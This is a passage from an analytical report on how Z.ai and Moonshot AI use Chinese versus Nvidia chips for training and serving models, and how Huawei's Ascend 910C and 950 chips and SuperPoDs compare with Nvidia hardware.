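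Ten thousand chips are a small part of a gigawatt. At an assumed 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling,

10,000 × 1.5 kilowatts = 15 megawatts

which is 1.5% of a gigawatt. Five such clusters would use 7.5%, and 100,000 chips would use 15%. To use the whole gigawatt, Z.ai would need about 670,000 chips. The figure must therefore describe what the site could eventually draw, or what its grid connection allows, unless Z.ai has far more chips than anyone has reported.

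It is also unclear from Z.ai's accounts who owns the site. On 30 June, three weeks before Bloomberg described the site as complete, all of the company's property and equipment was worth RMB 855 million (about $127 million). Of that, RMB 360 million came from buying the company Beijing Hongzuan in May. Spending the full $127 million on a single cluster of 10,000 chips would allow $12,700 per chip and leave nothing for buildings or power supply. A gigawatt site full of chips costs many billions of dollars. Z.ai did raise HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion) by selling new shares, but it received the money on 13 July, only a week before the Bloomberg report. It also reported no outstanding capital commitments at the end of June, so it had not agreed to pay for large construction work later.

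Most likely, another company paid for most of the site and Z.ai rents computing there. Z.ai lists its reliance on third parties for computing among its main business risks. The amount it owed for computing services almost doubled in six months to RMB 1.43 billion, and its prepayments, mostly for computing, rose from RMB 116 million to RMB 1.24 billion. "Its own data centre" may therefore mean a site reserved for Z.ai rather than one it owns. Renting would not make the site less useful for running models, but it would give Z.ai less control over which chips are installed.

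The timing of Bloomberg's report is also a reason for some caution. Z.ai's shares had fallen by more than 40% in a week, and they rose 37% the day after the report. Z.ai did not immediately answer Chang's request for comment. Unnamed people close to a company can benefit from favorable coverage after such a fall, although the August filing later supported the general claim of large-scale serving on Chinese chips.

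### GLM-5.3-Flash and the 100,000 chips

GLM-5.3-Flash, released in August, is a cheaper model for heavy everyday use. Before the release, Z.ai offered it anonymously as Ox-Alpha on two developer platforms, OpenRouter and OpenCode. The model handled more than 62 trillion tokens in six days, and Z.ai then disclosed that Chinese chips had served all of this traffic. In the filing, Z.ai calls this the first time it had "fully deployed a domestic chip cluster" for very large-scale traffic.

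If August was the first time, Z.ai had until then served its large-scale traffic at least partly from other chips, presumably Nvidia's. Z.ai makes the claim only for GLM-5.3-Flash, not for GLM-5.3, the stronger model it released the same month. Elsewhere in the filing, it calls domestic chips "a primary inference compute resource", which does not rule out others.

The model's design suits chips with limited memory. It has 320 billion parameters but uses only 18 billion for each token, and some of its layers use linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary instead of a cache that grows with the conversation. Z.ai names memory size and speed as the main weakness of the domestic chips, especially for conversations of up to a million tokens. It therefore divided the serving system into separate pools of chips for reading images, prefill and decode, so it could enlarge whichever pool ran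 short. Z.ai says the cost per token is now comparable to that of imported GPUs.

The best-known number in the filing is 100,000 chips. Chinese companies often state the size of a deployment as a "level" (十万级 is the 100,000 level), which gives the order of magnitude and can cover chips at several sites. English-language coverage has presented the number as a single system. Constellation Research's *Z.ai reports first half results, sales surge* describes an inference cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese chips. This is partly due to Z.ai's translation, because the English filing refers to "a cluster of over 100,000 domestic chips".

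Whether the 100,000 chips are in one cluster or several matters little for serving. At 8 bits per parameter, GLM-5.3-Flash takes up 320 gigabytes, so a copy needs at least five chips with 64 gigabytes each, and more once the users' caches are added. If Z.ai gives each copy 32 chips, 100,000 chips hold about 3,100 copies. The copies don't need to communicate with one another, so they could be spread across ten cities without users noticing. A training run, however, needs all its chips on one fast network. One network of 100,000 chips would be among the largest training machines anywhere, while ten separate groups of 10,000 would be far less useful for a single large run. Bloomberg's source described several clusters of more than 10,000 chips only six weeks before the filing, so the 100,000 figure is probably a total and is not evidence that Z.ai can train on that many chips at once.

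Is the total itself believable? The Ox-Alpha traffic allows a rough check. Sixty-two trillion tokens in six days is about 120 million per second, counting both the text the model read and the text it wrote. A model does roughly two operations per active parameter for each token:

120 million × 18 billion × 2 ≈ 4.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

Spread over 100,000 chips, that is 43 trillion operations per second each, or about a seventh of an Ascend 910B's peak, which is a normal load for serving. With only 10,000 chips, each would have needed 430 trillion, more than a 910B can manage. But coding tools resend much of the same text at every step, and a server can reuse its stored results for repeated text, so the real work may have been several times smaller. The traffic is consistent with 100,000 chips, but a few tens of thousands could also have handled it.

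Z.ai's accounts suggest that many of the chips started running only in the summer, when the new data centre opened and GLM-5.3-Flash was about to appear. Its cloud services cost RMB 622 million (about $93 million) to provide in the first half of 2026. If 100,000 chips had been running throughout those six months, that would be about 21 US cents per chip per hour, well below the usual rent for an AI chip of this class. Z.ai may book some serving costs elsewhere, for example under research, but a late start is the more probable explanation.

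### Whose chips are they?

Neither the filing nor the reports on the data centre name a manufacturer. All About Industries, a trade publication, reported that Z.ai had not disclosed who made the chips behind GLM-5.3-Flash, and that analysts guessed at a mixture including Ascend. The press has also mentioned Moore Threads, which makes GPUs in Beijing, and Hygon, which makes server processors and AI chips. Alderson, in *What GLM-5.3 Flash running on Chinese hardware actually means*, analyses only chips from Huawei's design arm, HiSilicon, because other Chinese makers are widely thought to be no further ahead. That is a sensible way to judge what Chinese hardware can do, but, as Alderson acknowledges, it does not identify Z.ai's supplier. Alderson adds that Z.ai published no figures for power use or tokens per second.

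Huawei is the most likely supplier. It is the only maker whose chips Z.ai has publicly named as training hardware, and the two companies have worked together since at least 2022. Few Chinese makers could supply that many chips. China Money Network's unsourced October article also points to Huawei.

Other evidence suggests that Z.ai uses chips from several makers. In June it agreed to pay RMB 292 million for 60% of XCore Sigma, a company spun off from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. XCore Sigma writes compilers, which translate programs into instructions for a particular chip, and other software that helps customers run models on AI chips from different vendors. Chang reported the purchase and the data centre as parts of one effort to relieve Z.ai's shortage of computing. A company with only Ascend chips would have less use for such software, and the purchase was large for Z.ai, at about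 a third of the value of all its property and equipment at the time. GLM-5 already ran on seven makes of chip, so Z.ai could have bought or rented whatever was available. Z.ai also designed its own network to link the chips that serve GLM-5.3-Flash. Huawei sells its largest systems with its own links between the chips, so Z.ai's network fits ordinary servers from one or more makers somewhat better. This is weak evidence, because a customer can also connect several Huawei systems through its own network.

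Z.ai may have legal reasons for its silence, but using several suppliers, or wanting to keep its bargaining position with them private, would explain it at least as well. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break US export law, because Huawei had probably developed or made them with American technology. A listed company with foreign shareholders might prefer not to disclose in a stock exchange filing that it uses 100,000 of them. But Z.ai publicly named Ascend in August 2025 and January 2026, after the warning.

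Ascend chips are probably part of the fleet and may well be the largest part. Their share cannot be estimated from public data, so calculations of Huawei's sales cannot count all 100,000 chips as Ascend.

### What Z.ai still trains on

The strongest sign that Z.ai still trains on American chips is that the remote-access rule could delay its GLM-5.5 model into 2027. Reuters reported this possible delay on 26 November, according to a summary by Yam News (2026), *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期*. The rule doesn't affect Chinese chips in China, so if Z.ai were training GLM-5.5 entirely on them, losing access to Nvidia chips abroad should not directly delay the training.

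The rule could also cause a delay in other ways. Z.ai has customers outside China, and if it serves some of them from rented Nvidia chips abroad, it might have to move that work to Chinese chips it had meant for training. It also uses models to write and check training data, and to produce the answers used in reinforcement learning. Both are largely inference, and Z.ai could be doing them on rented chips while pretraining elsewhere. The rule is not the only cause of the delay. Z.ai had already missed its planned November release, and one of Reuters' sources partly blamed American labs' success in blocking distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's answers.

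Still, the simplest explanation is that Z.ai depends on US chips for at least part of the training, and this fits the rest of the evidence. Z.ai has published detailed claims about serving models on Chinese chips and about training CodeGeeX and GLM-Image on them, but none about pretraining a flagship on them. For example, it explains how Chinese chips serve GLM-5.3-Flash but doesn't say which chips it trained the model on. That model's 30 trillion tokens of training data imply about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, similar to Kimi K2.

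GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released on 23 November to fill the gap left by GLM-5.5, does not show whether the company is short of training chips. Z.ai built it on an existing model of about 750 billion parameters and says that a new design lets it match models of 2 to 3 trillion. Reusing a trained model avoids most of the computing needed for pretraining, so a lab short of training chips would have good reason to do it, but a lab with plenty might also do it because it is quicker. Z.ai had already made GLM-5.3 solely by post-training GLM-5.2 for another month in the summer, when it could still rent Nvidia chips abroad without a licence.

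## What is Moonshot AI moving to Chinese chips?

By 5 December 2026, no known report had described Moonshot training a Kimi model on Chinese chips or running a service on them for its own users. Reuters reported on 26 November that the company plans to approach Chinese chip makers about training. Almost everything else known about Moonshot's hardware concerns Nvidia chips, which it mostly rents, preferably abroad.

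### The Nvidia chips Moonshot uses

InfoQ (2025) reported that Moonshot trained Kimi K2, its 2025 flagship, on a cluster of Nvidia H800s. Nvidia could sell that chip in China until October 2023, so Moonshot or any company it rented them from may well have obtained them legally. According to OODAloop's *Moonshot AI plans larger model despite US chip restrictions*, three people familiar with the matter told The Information that Moonshot trained K3 on Nvidia chips including the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B300. Two of them said Moonshot wanted more Blackwell chips to prepare for models such as Kimi K4.

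Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in July that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and also used GB300s in Thailand, probably for training. (A GB300 combines Blackwell GPUs with a general-purpose Nvidia processor.) *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that Kratsios said this broke US export rules, and that neither Moonshot nor Nvidia answered requests for comment. Ferreira (2026) added in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* that Moonshot would have had to get around China's import controls as well as US export controls.

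The Information's sources support the claim that Moonshot used Blackwell chips, but not the claim that it acquired any. Supplying the servers to Moonshot would have required a US licence wherever they were located, because the company is headquartered in Beijing. Renting GB300s in Thailand was probably lawful in July, before the remote-access rule.

Moonshot also has a large domestic supplier in Alibaba, which gives it access to about 20,000 Nvidia chips, according to press reports in August. That is the largest number of chips in any of these reports. Alibaba is an investor in Moonshot, but it also competes with Moonshot by developing the Qwen models. Moonshot therefore depends on a company that may want the same chips for its own work.

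*Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) summarises the financing documents behind Bloomberg's 10 November report on Moonshot's chip supply. According to the documents, Moonshot agreed in August to rent 32 servers with B300 chips in Qingyang, a computing hub in western China, for 432 million yuan ($64.8 million). The servers belonged to Lingmeixin, a Beijing company that describes itself as a distributor of DJI drones. Lingmeixin had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. It borrowed 200 million yuan from a Beijing bank to pay for them, with the servers and the Moonshot contract as security.

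Moonshot disputes the documents. It said it has no business relationship with the owner and neither took part in the financing nor approved it. After Bloomberg asked for comment, Moonshot's name disappeared from the records. None of this settles who is right. A borrower has an obvious reason to show a bank a contract with a famous tenant, whether or not the contract is real. Moonshot was preparing to list in Hong Kong early in 2027, so it had an equally obvious reason to avoid being linked to banned chips. As Stan reports it, Moonshot denied involvement with this owner and this loan, but did not deny using B300s in China.

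If the contract is genuine, its most useful detail is the rent of about $2 million per server, which Bloomberg put at roughly 350% above the US rate, or 4.5 times as much. A lab that could do the same work on Chinese chips would be unlikely to pay that. The premium also explains why Moonshot would rather rent abroad.

### Losing the foreign supply

The remote-access rule hit that preference immediately. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre in the week the rule came out, according to two people cited in The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The deal was almost certainly far above the limit for renting without a licence. That limit is around 200 B300s, and at an assumed $4 per chip per hour, renting 200 chips costs

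200 × 8,760 hours × $4 ≈ $7 million a year

so Moonshot would have needed two decades to spend $150 million without exceeding it. Indonesia is also one of the five countries to which suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips at all.

Moonshot had begun looking for computing capacity in Europe before the rule. On 5 November, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* cited a CNBC report that the company was in talks with at least one data centre about clusters of 8,000 or more GPUs. Moonshot mainly wanted them for inference, but also asked about computing for training.

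A cluster of that size would do for either. K3 uses 104 billion parameters on each token, according to its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Suppose it learned from 30 trillion tokens, about as many as Z.ai's GLM-5:

6 × 104 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations

A cluster of 8,000 B300s on one fast network would finish this in about a month at 40% of its top speed on 16-bit numbers. The 32 eight-chip servers in Qingyang would take more than two and a half years. They could therefore help with serving, experiments or post-training, but could not replace a large foreign cluster.

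Moonshot cannot avoid the rule by going to Europe, because the rule applies based on where the customer is headquartered. If the 8,000 chips were B300s, the cluster would be about 40 times the limit. Moonshot could still ask an operator to apply for a licence. It could also rent small blocks of chips from unconnected operators, which would be good enough for inference but of little use for pretraining its next flagship model.

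### The approach to Chinese chip makers

Moonshot was interested in Chinese chips before the November rule. In February it wrote on social media that it was acutely short of computing power and invited more providers to join its supplier network. MLex's *Chinese AI startup Moonshot eyes domestic chips as computing shortage deepens* (2026) reported that the company was exploring how to adapt its systems to domestic chips. More than nine months later, Reuters' source was still describing a plan to talk to chip makers. Either the exploration had not got far, or it had concerned inference and Moonshot was only now considering training.

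Inference is much easier to move to Chinese chips than training, but Moonshot has other options for inference. It can rent small blocks of Nvidia chips abroad, and it can let other companies run K3 for their own customers. People's Daily Online's *US cloud giants in talks to host China's Kimi K3* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Moonshot was discussing revenue-sharing deals with Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Pretraining needs thousands of connected chips under Moonshot's control, and the rule has made those very hard to rent abroad. Moonshot's search for inference capacity in Europe is therefore compatible with its approach to Chinese chip makers about training. Both fit SemiAnalysis's forecast that Chinese labs will bring training home and run inference abroad.

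No known report since 26 November names Huawei as the company Moonshot approached, or describes a contract or a specific use for the chips. Huawei is an obvious candidate because of its size. Alibaba is another because it already supplies Moonshot and designs AI chips through its T-Head unit. DIGITIMES reported that Alibaba's cloud business also announced support for K3 at the same time as Huawei.

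### What Huawei announced for Kimi K3

The best-documented link between Kimi and Ascend is Huawei's own work. Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July, and the next day Huawei announced "day-0" support for K3 training and inference on Ascend. Phoenix Technology's *华为官宣昇腾0day支持Kimi K3的训练适配及推理部署* (2026) reproduces the announcement.

Huawei said it had completed the basic adaptation for "reduced-layer training" (减层训练) of K3 on the Atlas 800 A3 server and the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, which both use the Ascend 910C. It used MindSpeed MM, its library for training models that handle images as well as text. It also worked on kernels, on splitting the work between chips and on saving memory.

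A language model is a stack of layers that each token passes through in turn. K3 has 93 layers, of which 69 use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), a form of linear attention, and 24 use a more conventional kind. In a reduced-layer run, engineers keep the design of the layers but use far fewer of them. Because K3 repeats two kinds of layer in a ratio of about three to one, three KDA layers and one conventional layer represent the full model reasonably well.

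The miniature saves a great deal of hardware. Each layer has about 30 billion parameters, so by the rule of thumb of 16 bytes per parameter, the training state takes up

4 × 30 billion × 16 bytes ≈ 1.9 terabytes

An Atlas 800 A3 has about 1 terabyte of memory, so two servers can barely hold the four layers, not counting intermediate results. The full model's 45 terabytes would need at least 44 servers. Huawei did not say how many layers it kept, how many chips it used or how long the run lasted, so the four-layer figure is only an illustration.

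Such a run is a sensible way to test the software. It shows whether every operation in K3 has a working kernel on Ascend, including those in the backward pass used in training. Engineers can compare the results with those from an Nvidia chip and find faulty kernels in minutes. They can also check that the program splits a layer correctly across several chips.

The four-layer run cannot show that Ascend can train K3. Small numerical errors that are harmless in four layers may build up over 93. Training the whole model also requires hundreds of chips to pass on intermediate results and exchange tokens between experts, and the network may become the bottleneck. A short test cannot show how often a cluster of thousands of chips will break down over months. The run also produces nothing a user would want, because a four-layer K3 is a different and very poor model.

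By launch day, other teams had done more with K3 on Nvidia chips. LMSYS, the group behind the SGLang serving software, ran reinforcement learning on the full K3 with 64 GB300s, according to its *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026). In 12 hours the model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 43.3% to 76.7%. LMSYS left K3's own parameters fixed and trained only small additions to them, which takes far less compute than full training, but the run used all 93 layers. Ascend chips have also been used to train full-size models. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, describes a June run that adjusted every parameter of that model on 1,000 910Cs. Huawei announced nothing comparable for K3.

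Huawei also appears to have done the K3 training work itself. Ascend's *Kimi-K2.5 使用指南* (2026), a similar guide that Huawei published for the previous model in February, includes changes by its own staff. The K3 code was still incomplete at launch, and a contributor later added a way to split long texts across chips in suis-moi's *feta*.

**Inference.** Huawei said customers could deploy K3 quickly through SGLang and vLLM-Ascend, the version of vLLM for Huawei's chips. SGLang and vLLM are open-source serving engines, programs that load a model, group users' requests and manage the cache.

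vLLM-Ascend's guide, *Kimi-K3*, describes how to run the whole model, with all 93 layers and 896 experts, on four Atlas 800 A3 servers. Each server has 16 processors with 64 gigabytes of memory apiece (software counts one 910C as two processors), so the four servers have about 4.1 terabytes in total. The model's 1.49 terabytes of weights would fit into two servers, but with little room left for users' caches and for the buffers the processors use to exchange data.

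By comparison, one server with eight B300s is just big enough to hold K3, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). The previous generation also needed far less Ascend hardware. vLLM-Ascend's *Kimi-K2.6* lists a single Atlas 800 A3 for that model.

The K3 guide is for people willing to experiment. It relies on a development build of the software and limits each conversation to 133,120 tokens, about an eighth of what K3 can handle, though users with enough memory can raise the limit. The guide explains how to measure speed but gives no results. For comparison, vLLM published a single-user speed of 118 tokens per second on 16 Nvidia GB300s at launch.

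Huawei said that SuperPoDs built from its newer Ascend 950 chips natively support K3's weights, which Moonshot released in a 4-bit format called MXFP4. Moonshot trained K3 to tolerate the loss of precision. The 910C cannot calculate in this format, so the guide for the Atlas 800 A3 uses a converted copy of the weights, which needs a new accuracy check.

This is an advantage of the new generation, but the announcement lists the number formats the chip supports and includes no results from K3 running on a 950. The vLLM-Ascend instructions apply only to the A3 machines.

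### Who serves Kimi on Ascend

Huawei's cloud business began offering the earlier Kimi K2.6 to developers in April, according to Huawei Cloud Developer Alliance's *Kimi K2.6 Launches on Huawei Cloud*. It said it had adapted the model and cut the wait for the first token by 10% by sending requests to machines that already held the relevant cache. Huawei Cloud is therefore the most likely company to serve K3 from Ascend too. Any other cloud company, or a customer such as a bank with four suitable servers, can do the same with the public guide.

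None of them needs Moonshot's chips, and they may not need its help. Moonshot's engineers did help prepare K3 for other hardware when LMSYS developed SGLang's launch support with Moonshot and Nvidia. Moonshot had also written some of its own kernels for Nvidia GPUs. This suggests that in July it was still focusing mainly on Nvidia's chips.

Moonshot can still benefit when others run Kimi on Ascend. In July it turned away new subscribers because it lacked capacity. Developers who use Kimi through Huawei Cloud put no load on Moonshot's clusters, though they may not bring it any revenue. If Moonshot later rents Ascend chips for its own users, the initial software it needs will already exist.

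### Z.ai and Moonshot compared

| | Z.ai | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|
| Serving its own users on Chinese chips | Yes, on more than 100,000 chips by its own count | No known case |
| Training on Ascend | GLM-Image, and CodeGeeX with partners | No known case |
| Chips used to train the flagship | Undisclosed, probably American in part | Nvidia, including Blackwell, according to unnamed people |
| Next reported step | More use of a data centre with Chinese chips | Talks with Chinese chip makers about training |

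Z.ai is well ahead of Moonshot, largely because its Entity List status and customer demand pushed it towards Chinese chips early. Moonshot could keep renting Blackwell chips abroad until November 2026, so it had much less reason to spend engineers' time on another make of chip.

Moonshot's model is also harder to move. K3 uses almost six times as many parameters on each token as Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, so the same chips could process only about a sixth as many tokens, even if they had enough memory. Moonshot could follow Z.ai's example and build a smaller Kimi for everyday use, which would free more of its Nvidia chips for K3 and training.

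## How do Huawei's Ascend chips compare with Nvidia's?

Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950DT, has about as much memory as Nvidia's H200 and half its arithmetic speed at 8 bits. Nvidia's newer B300 is four to seven times faster than the 950DT at arithmetic, depending on the number format, but has only twice the memory and twice the memory speed. The number of Ascends a lab needs to replace its Nvidia chips therefore depends heavily on the workload.

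The table gives peak speeds per chip, in trillions of operations per second. It leaves out the higher "sparse" speeds that Nvidia advertises for calculations in which the chip can skip some of the numbers. The Nvidia figures come mostly from the company's data sheets. Xu (2025) announced round figures for the 950 in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a keynote speech for Huawei, and Huawei has since listed exact ones for each version. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, supplied the figure for the 910C's memory and converted both companies' link speeds to the same basis.

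| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia H20 | Nvidia H200 | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at 16 bits | 780 | 486 | 547 | 148 | 989 | 2,250 |
| Speed at 8 bits | about 1,500, whole numbers only | 919 | 1,034 | 296 | 1,979 | 4,500 |
| Speed at 4 bits | no support | 1,784 | 2,007 | no support | no support | 13,500 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 128 | 128 | 144 | 96 | 141 | 288 |
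| Memory speed (terabytes per second) | 3.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 8.0 |
| Link speed, each way (terabytes per second) | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Power | about 1,400 W with its share of the system | under 600 W as a 28-core card | no known figure | 400 W | 700 W | 1,100 to 1,400 W |
| First deliveries | 2025 | early 2026 | second half of 2026 | 2024 | 2024 | second half of 2025 |

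The 910C's 16-bit speed comes from dividing Xu's figure for a whole system, 300,000 trillion operations per second, by its 384 chips. The 910C's power figure also covers cooling, links and other equipment, so it isn't comparable with the other chips' power figures. The B300 in Nvidia's GB300 systems is about 10% faster than the B300 in the table and reaches 15,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits.

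The 950DT is clearly better than Nvidia's H20, with 3.5 times the speed at 8 bits and the same memory speed. The 950PR has about half the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's H100 and H200, which have the same processor, and its memory is slower than theirs. TrendForce, a market research firm, relayed a claim that the 950PR falls between the two, but that is true only of its memory size, which is 128 gigabytes compared with 80 for the H100 and 141 for the H200.

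Huawei planned the 950DT for the last quarter of 2026. In September it said 950 SuperPoDs were already in commercial use, according to Caijing's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026), a report on the company's annual conference. It did not specify which version of the chip they used. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) reported that Huawei Cloud would start renting 950 clusters to customers in China on 30 September and to customers abroad on 30 November.

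### How an Ascend chip works

An Ascend chip multiplies tables of numbers in specialised circuits called cube cores. Vector cores do the rest, such as adding lists of numbers, rescaling them and converting their format. The 950's design groups each cube core with two vector cores and has room for 36 of these groups. SemiAnalysis's *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) compares the cube core with the matrix unit in Google's TPU chips. On an Ascend, however, the cube and vector cores are separate processors that each run their own program.

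Each attention layer moves data from cube cores to vector cores and back. A cube core first multiplies the numbers that describe the current token by the keys of earlier tokens, which gives each earlier token a score. Vector cores turn the scores into weights that add up to one. A cube core then uses the weights to average the tokens' values.

Each small block of an Nvidia GPU contains both matrix circuits and general-purpose circuits, which share fast local memory, and caches fetch much of the data automatically. An Ascend program has to manage more of the data transfers explicitly. It copies a block of numbers from main memory into a small buffer beside the cube core, waits for a signal that the copy is complete, and starts the multiplication. It then copies the result to memory that a vector core can read. On the 910C, this is memory shared by the whole chip, because the cube and vector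 cores have no direct connection.

A good kernel runs these steps at the same time. While the cube core multiplies one block, the copying circuits fetch the next and the vector cores finish the previous one. If any step is too slow, it delays the others, and the chip runs well below the speed in the table.

The 950 also has a few small general-purpose processors, which do irregular work such as dividing conversations of different lengths among the cores. A separate communication engine exchanges data with other chips without taking up the cores' time.

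Each package contains two processor dies, or separate pieces of silicon. Software treats the two dies in a 910C as separate processors, but those in a 950 share memory, so a program can use all 144 gigabytes of a 950DT as a single pool.

### What SemiAnalysis found on a 950PR

Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, tested a 950PR with 28 cube cores and 56 vector cores. One of their tests measured the delay in reaching data through pointer chasing, in which each number the chip reads gives the address of the next, so it cannot fetch anything in advance. A read took about 134 nanoseconds with up to 18 copies of the test running at once, and 182 with 56 copies, one for each vector core. With 64 copies it took 391, probably because the last eight had to wait for a second turn.

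That jump affects anyone who writes kernels, because Huawei also sells a 950PR with 64 vector cores. A kernel that splits its work into 64 equal parts suits that version but could take nearly twice as long on the one Shan and Patel tested.

They also timed reads from every core across 128 megabytes of data. The cores fell into two groups that matched the two dies, so each core evidently reaches some addresses faster than others, even though programs see a single memory. They then ran heavy traffic on one core and measured how much its neighbours slowed down. The results suggested that the groups of cube and vector cores share some resources in sets of three. Programmers who want a fast kernel therefore have to consider where its data is and what the neighbouring cores are doing. These tests cover the chip's layout and delays, but not the arithmetic speeds that Huawei advertises.

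Shan and Patel found many variants of the 950, with different core counts, cache sizes and memory stack heights, though some may exist only for testing. They say this is because only a fraction of Huawei's dies and memory stacks meet the full specification. Chip makers usually sell imperfect chips with the faulty parts switched off. According to Shan and Patel, Nvidia sorts only its processors this way, while Huawei also sorts its memory and pairs the weaker memory with the weaker processors.

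Huawei lists two versions of the 950PR, which use 32 and 28 of the chip's 36 cube cores. The 28-core version has 112 gigabytes of memory and reaches 1,561 trillion operations per second at 4 bits. Shan and Patel tested a chip with 28 cores and 128 gigabytes, which matches neither version. The 950DT comes with 36, 32 or 28 cube cores and either 144 or 96 gigabytes. Epoch AI assumes that those shipped in 2026 have 96. Holding the 1.49 terabytes of Kimi K3's weights takes 11 chips with 144 gigabytes each, or 16 with 96. A lab that mixes versions in one training run has to give the weaker chips less work or leave the stronger ones idle until the weaker ones finish.

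Huawei says the 950PR uses a low-cost HBM of its own design, but Epoch AI thinks the memory is probably closer to LPDDR, the slower and cheaper kind used in phones and laptops. Epoch AI points to a purported photograph that shows the memory too far from the processor to be HBM, and to how little HBM Chinese factories could make when the chip went into production. Either way, the 950PR reads its memory at half the 910C's speed, which is a serious weakness in decode but matters much less in prefill.

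### Why the 910C suits newer models badly

The 910C calculates with 16-bit floating-point numbers and 8-bit whole numbers. Many newer models use 8-bit or 4-bit floating point instead. DeepSeek V4, for example, stores its experts in 4 bits and its attention layers in 8.

A floating-point number uses some bits for its size and some for its digits, so its possible values are close together near zero and further apart for large numbers, while the values of a whole-number format are evenly spaced. Suppose one number in a group is 127 and most of the others are about 0.4. A common 8-bit floating-point format stores these as 128 and 0.406, which is close enough. An 8-bit whole-number format needs steps of about 1 to reach 127, so it rounds every 0.4 to 0.

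Engineers can reduce the damage by giving smaller groups of numbers their own scaling factors or by treating extreme values separately. DeepSeek has served models on the 910C after converting them to 8-bit whole numbers, according to *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the newsletter Tech Buzz China. But each new model needs its own conversion, as K3 did.

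Conversion is riskier in training because the corrections to the parameters vary widely in size. Calculating at 16 bits is the safe choice on a 910C, but it loses the memory and time savings of lower precision.

The 950 calculates directly in 8-bit and 4-bit floating point, and its speed roughly doubles each time the number of bits halves. Xu also announced HiF8, Huawei's own 8-bit format, and claimed that it is nearly as precise as 16-bit numbers.

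Another change helps models that look up only selected parts of a long conversation. The 910C fetches at least 512 bytes from memory at a time, while the 950 can fetch as little as 128. If a model needs 128 bytes from each of many scattered places, three quarters of the data a 910C fetches is unneeded.

At 16-bit precision, the newer 950DT is 30% slower than the 910C because it has much less silicon. Epoch AI puts the 910C's two dies at about 665 square millimetres each and the 950's at about 400 each. Per square millimetre, the 950DT is about 16% faster. Epoch AI suggests the dies are probably smaller because Huawei now relies much more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, whereas the Taiwanese company TSMC reportedly made many of the dies in the 910C. A larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects spoiled 30% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres, the same defect rate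 would leave about 35% of 400-square-millimetre dies intact, but only 18% of 665-square-millimetre ones.

### SuperPoDs

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD joins 384 of its 910Cs, while Nvidia's NVL72 rack joins 72 GPUs. At 16 bits the totals are:

384 × 780 trillion ≈ 300,000 trillion operations per second

72 × 2,500 trillion = 180,000 trillion operations per second

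The SuperPoD is about 1.7 times as fast on paper as a rack of Blackwell chips, and it has 49 terabytes of memory, compared with 21 in a GB300 rack. Large mixture-of-experts models can use that memory well. K3 has 896 experts in each layer, which works out to about 12 per chip across 72 chips, but only two or three per chip across 384. With fewer experts, each chip has fewer parameters to store and read, and more memory left for users' caches.

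The most obvious drawback of Huawei's system is its power use. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) found in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that the system uses 2.6 times as much energy per operation as Nvidia's GB200 rack. Because it is also 1.7 times as fast, it draws more than four times as much power. They consider this less of a problem in China, where power is abundant.

Some of the power goes into links. Copper cables carry fast signals only a short distance, so a machine that fills many cabinets needs optical modules, which turn electrical signals into light and back. Patel and colleagues counted 14 of them per chip, or about 5,400 in one SuperPoD. newswit's *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (2026), a Huawei press release, gives figures for a larger machine in the coming 960 generation. Its 4,096 chips would have needed 48,000 conventional modules. Replacing them with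 5,500 newer optical units saves more than 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts per chip, and doubles the time the system runs without a fault. If the new optics account for all of that improvement, the old modules would have caused half the faults.

Using more chips also makes failures more frequent. Suppose each chip fails on average once in 50,000 hours. A job on 1,000 B300s would lose a chip about every 50 hours. The same job on 4,400 950DTs, which have the same total speed at 8 bits, would lose one about every 11 hours, not counting link failures.

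Xu announced a SuperPoD with up to 8,192 Ascend 950 chips in 160 cabinets, and said it would have 56.8 times as many processors as Nvidia's planned NVL144 and 6.7 times the computing power. By Huawei's own figures, one Nvidia processor has about 8.5 times the computing power of one Ascend 950. Nvidia at that time counted the two dies in each package as separate processors, so a complete Rubin chip has about 17 times the computing power of one Ascend 950.

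Huawei has shown a much smaller machine so far. The 950 SuperPoD on display in July 2026 had 1,024 chips, according to 董 (2026) in *华为全联接大会*. Xinhua's *中 화웨이, 차세대 AI 컴퓨팅 인프라 '성텅960슈퍼팟' 공개* (2026) also gives 1,024 as the current maximum, and gives 4,096 as the maximum for the next generation. Xu had promised 15,488 for that generation.

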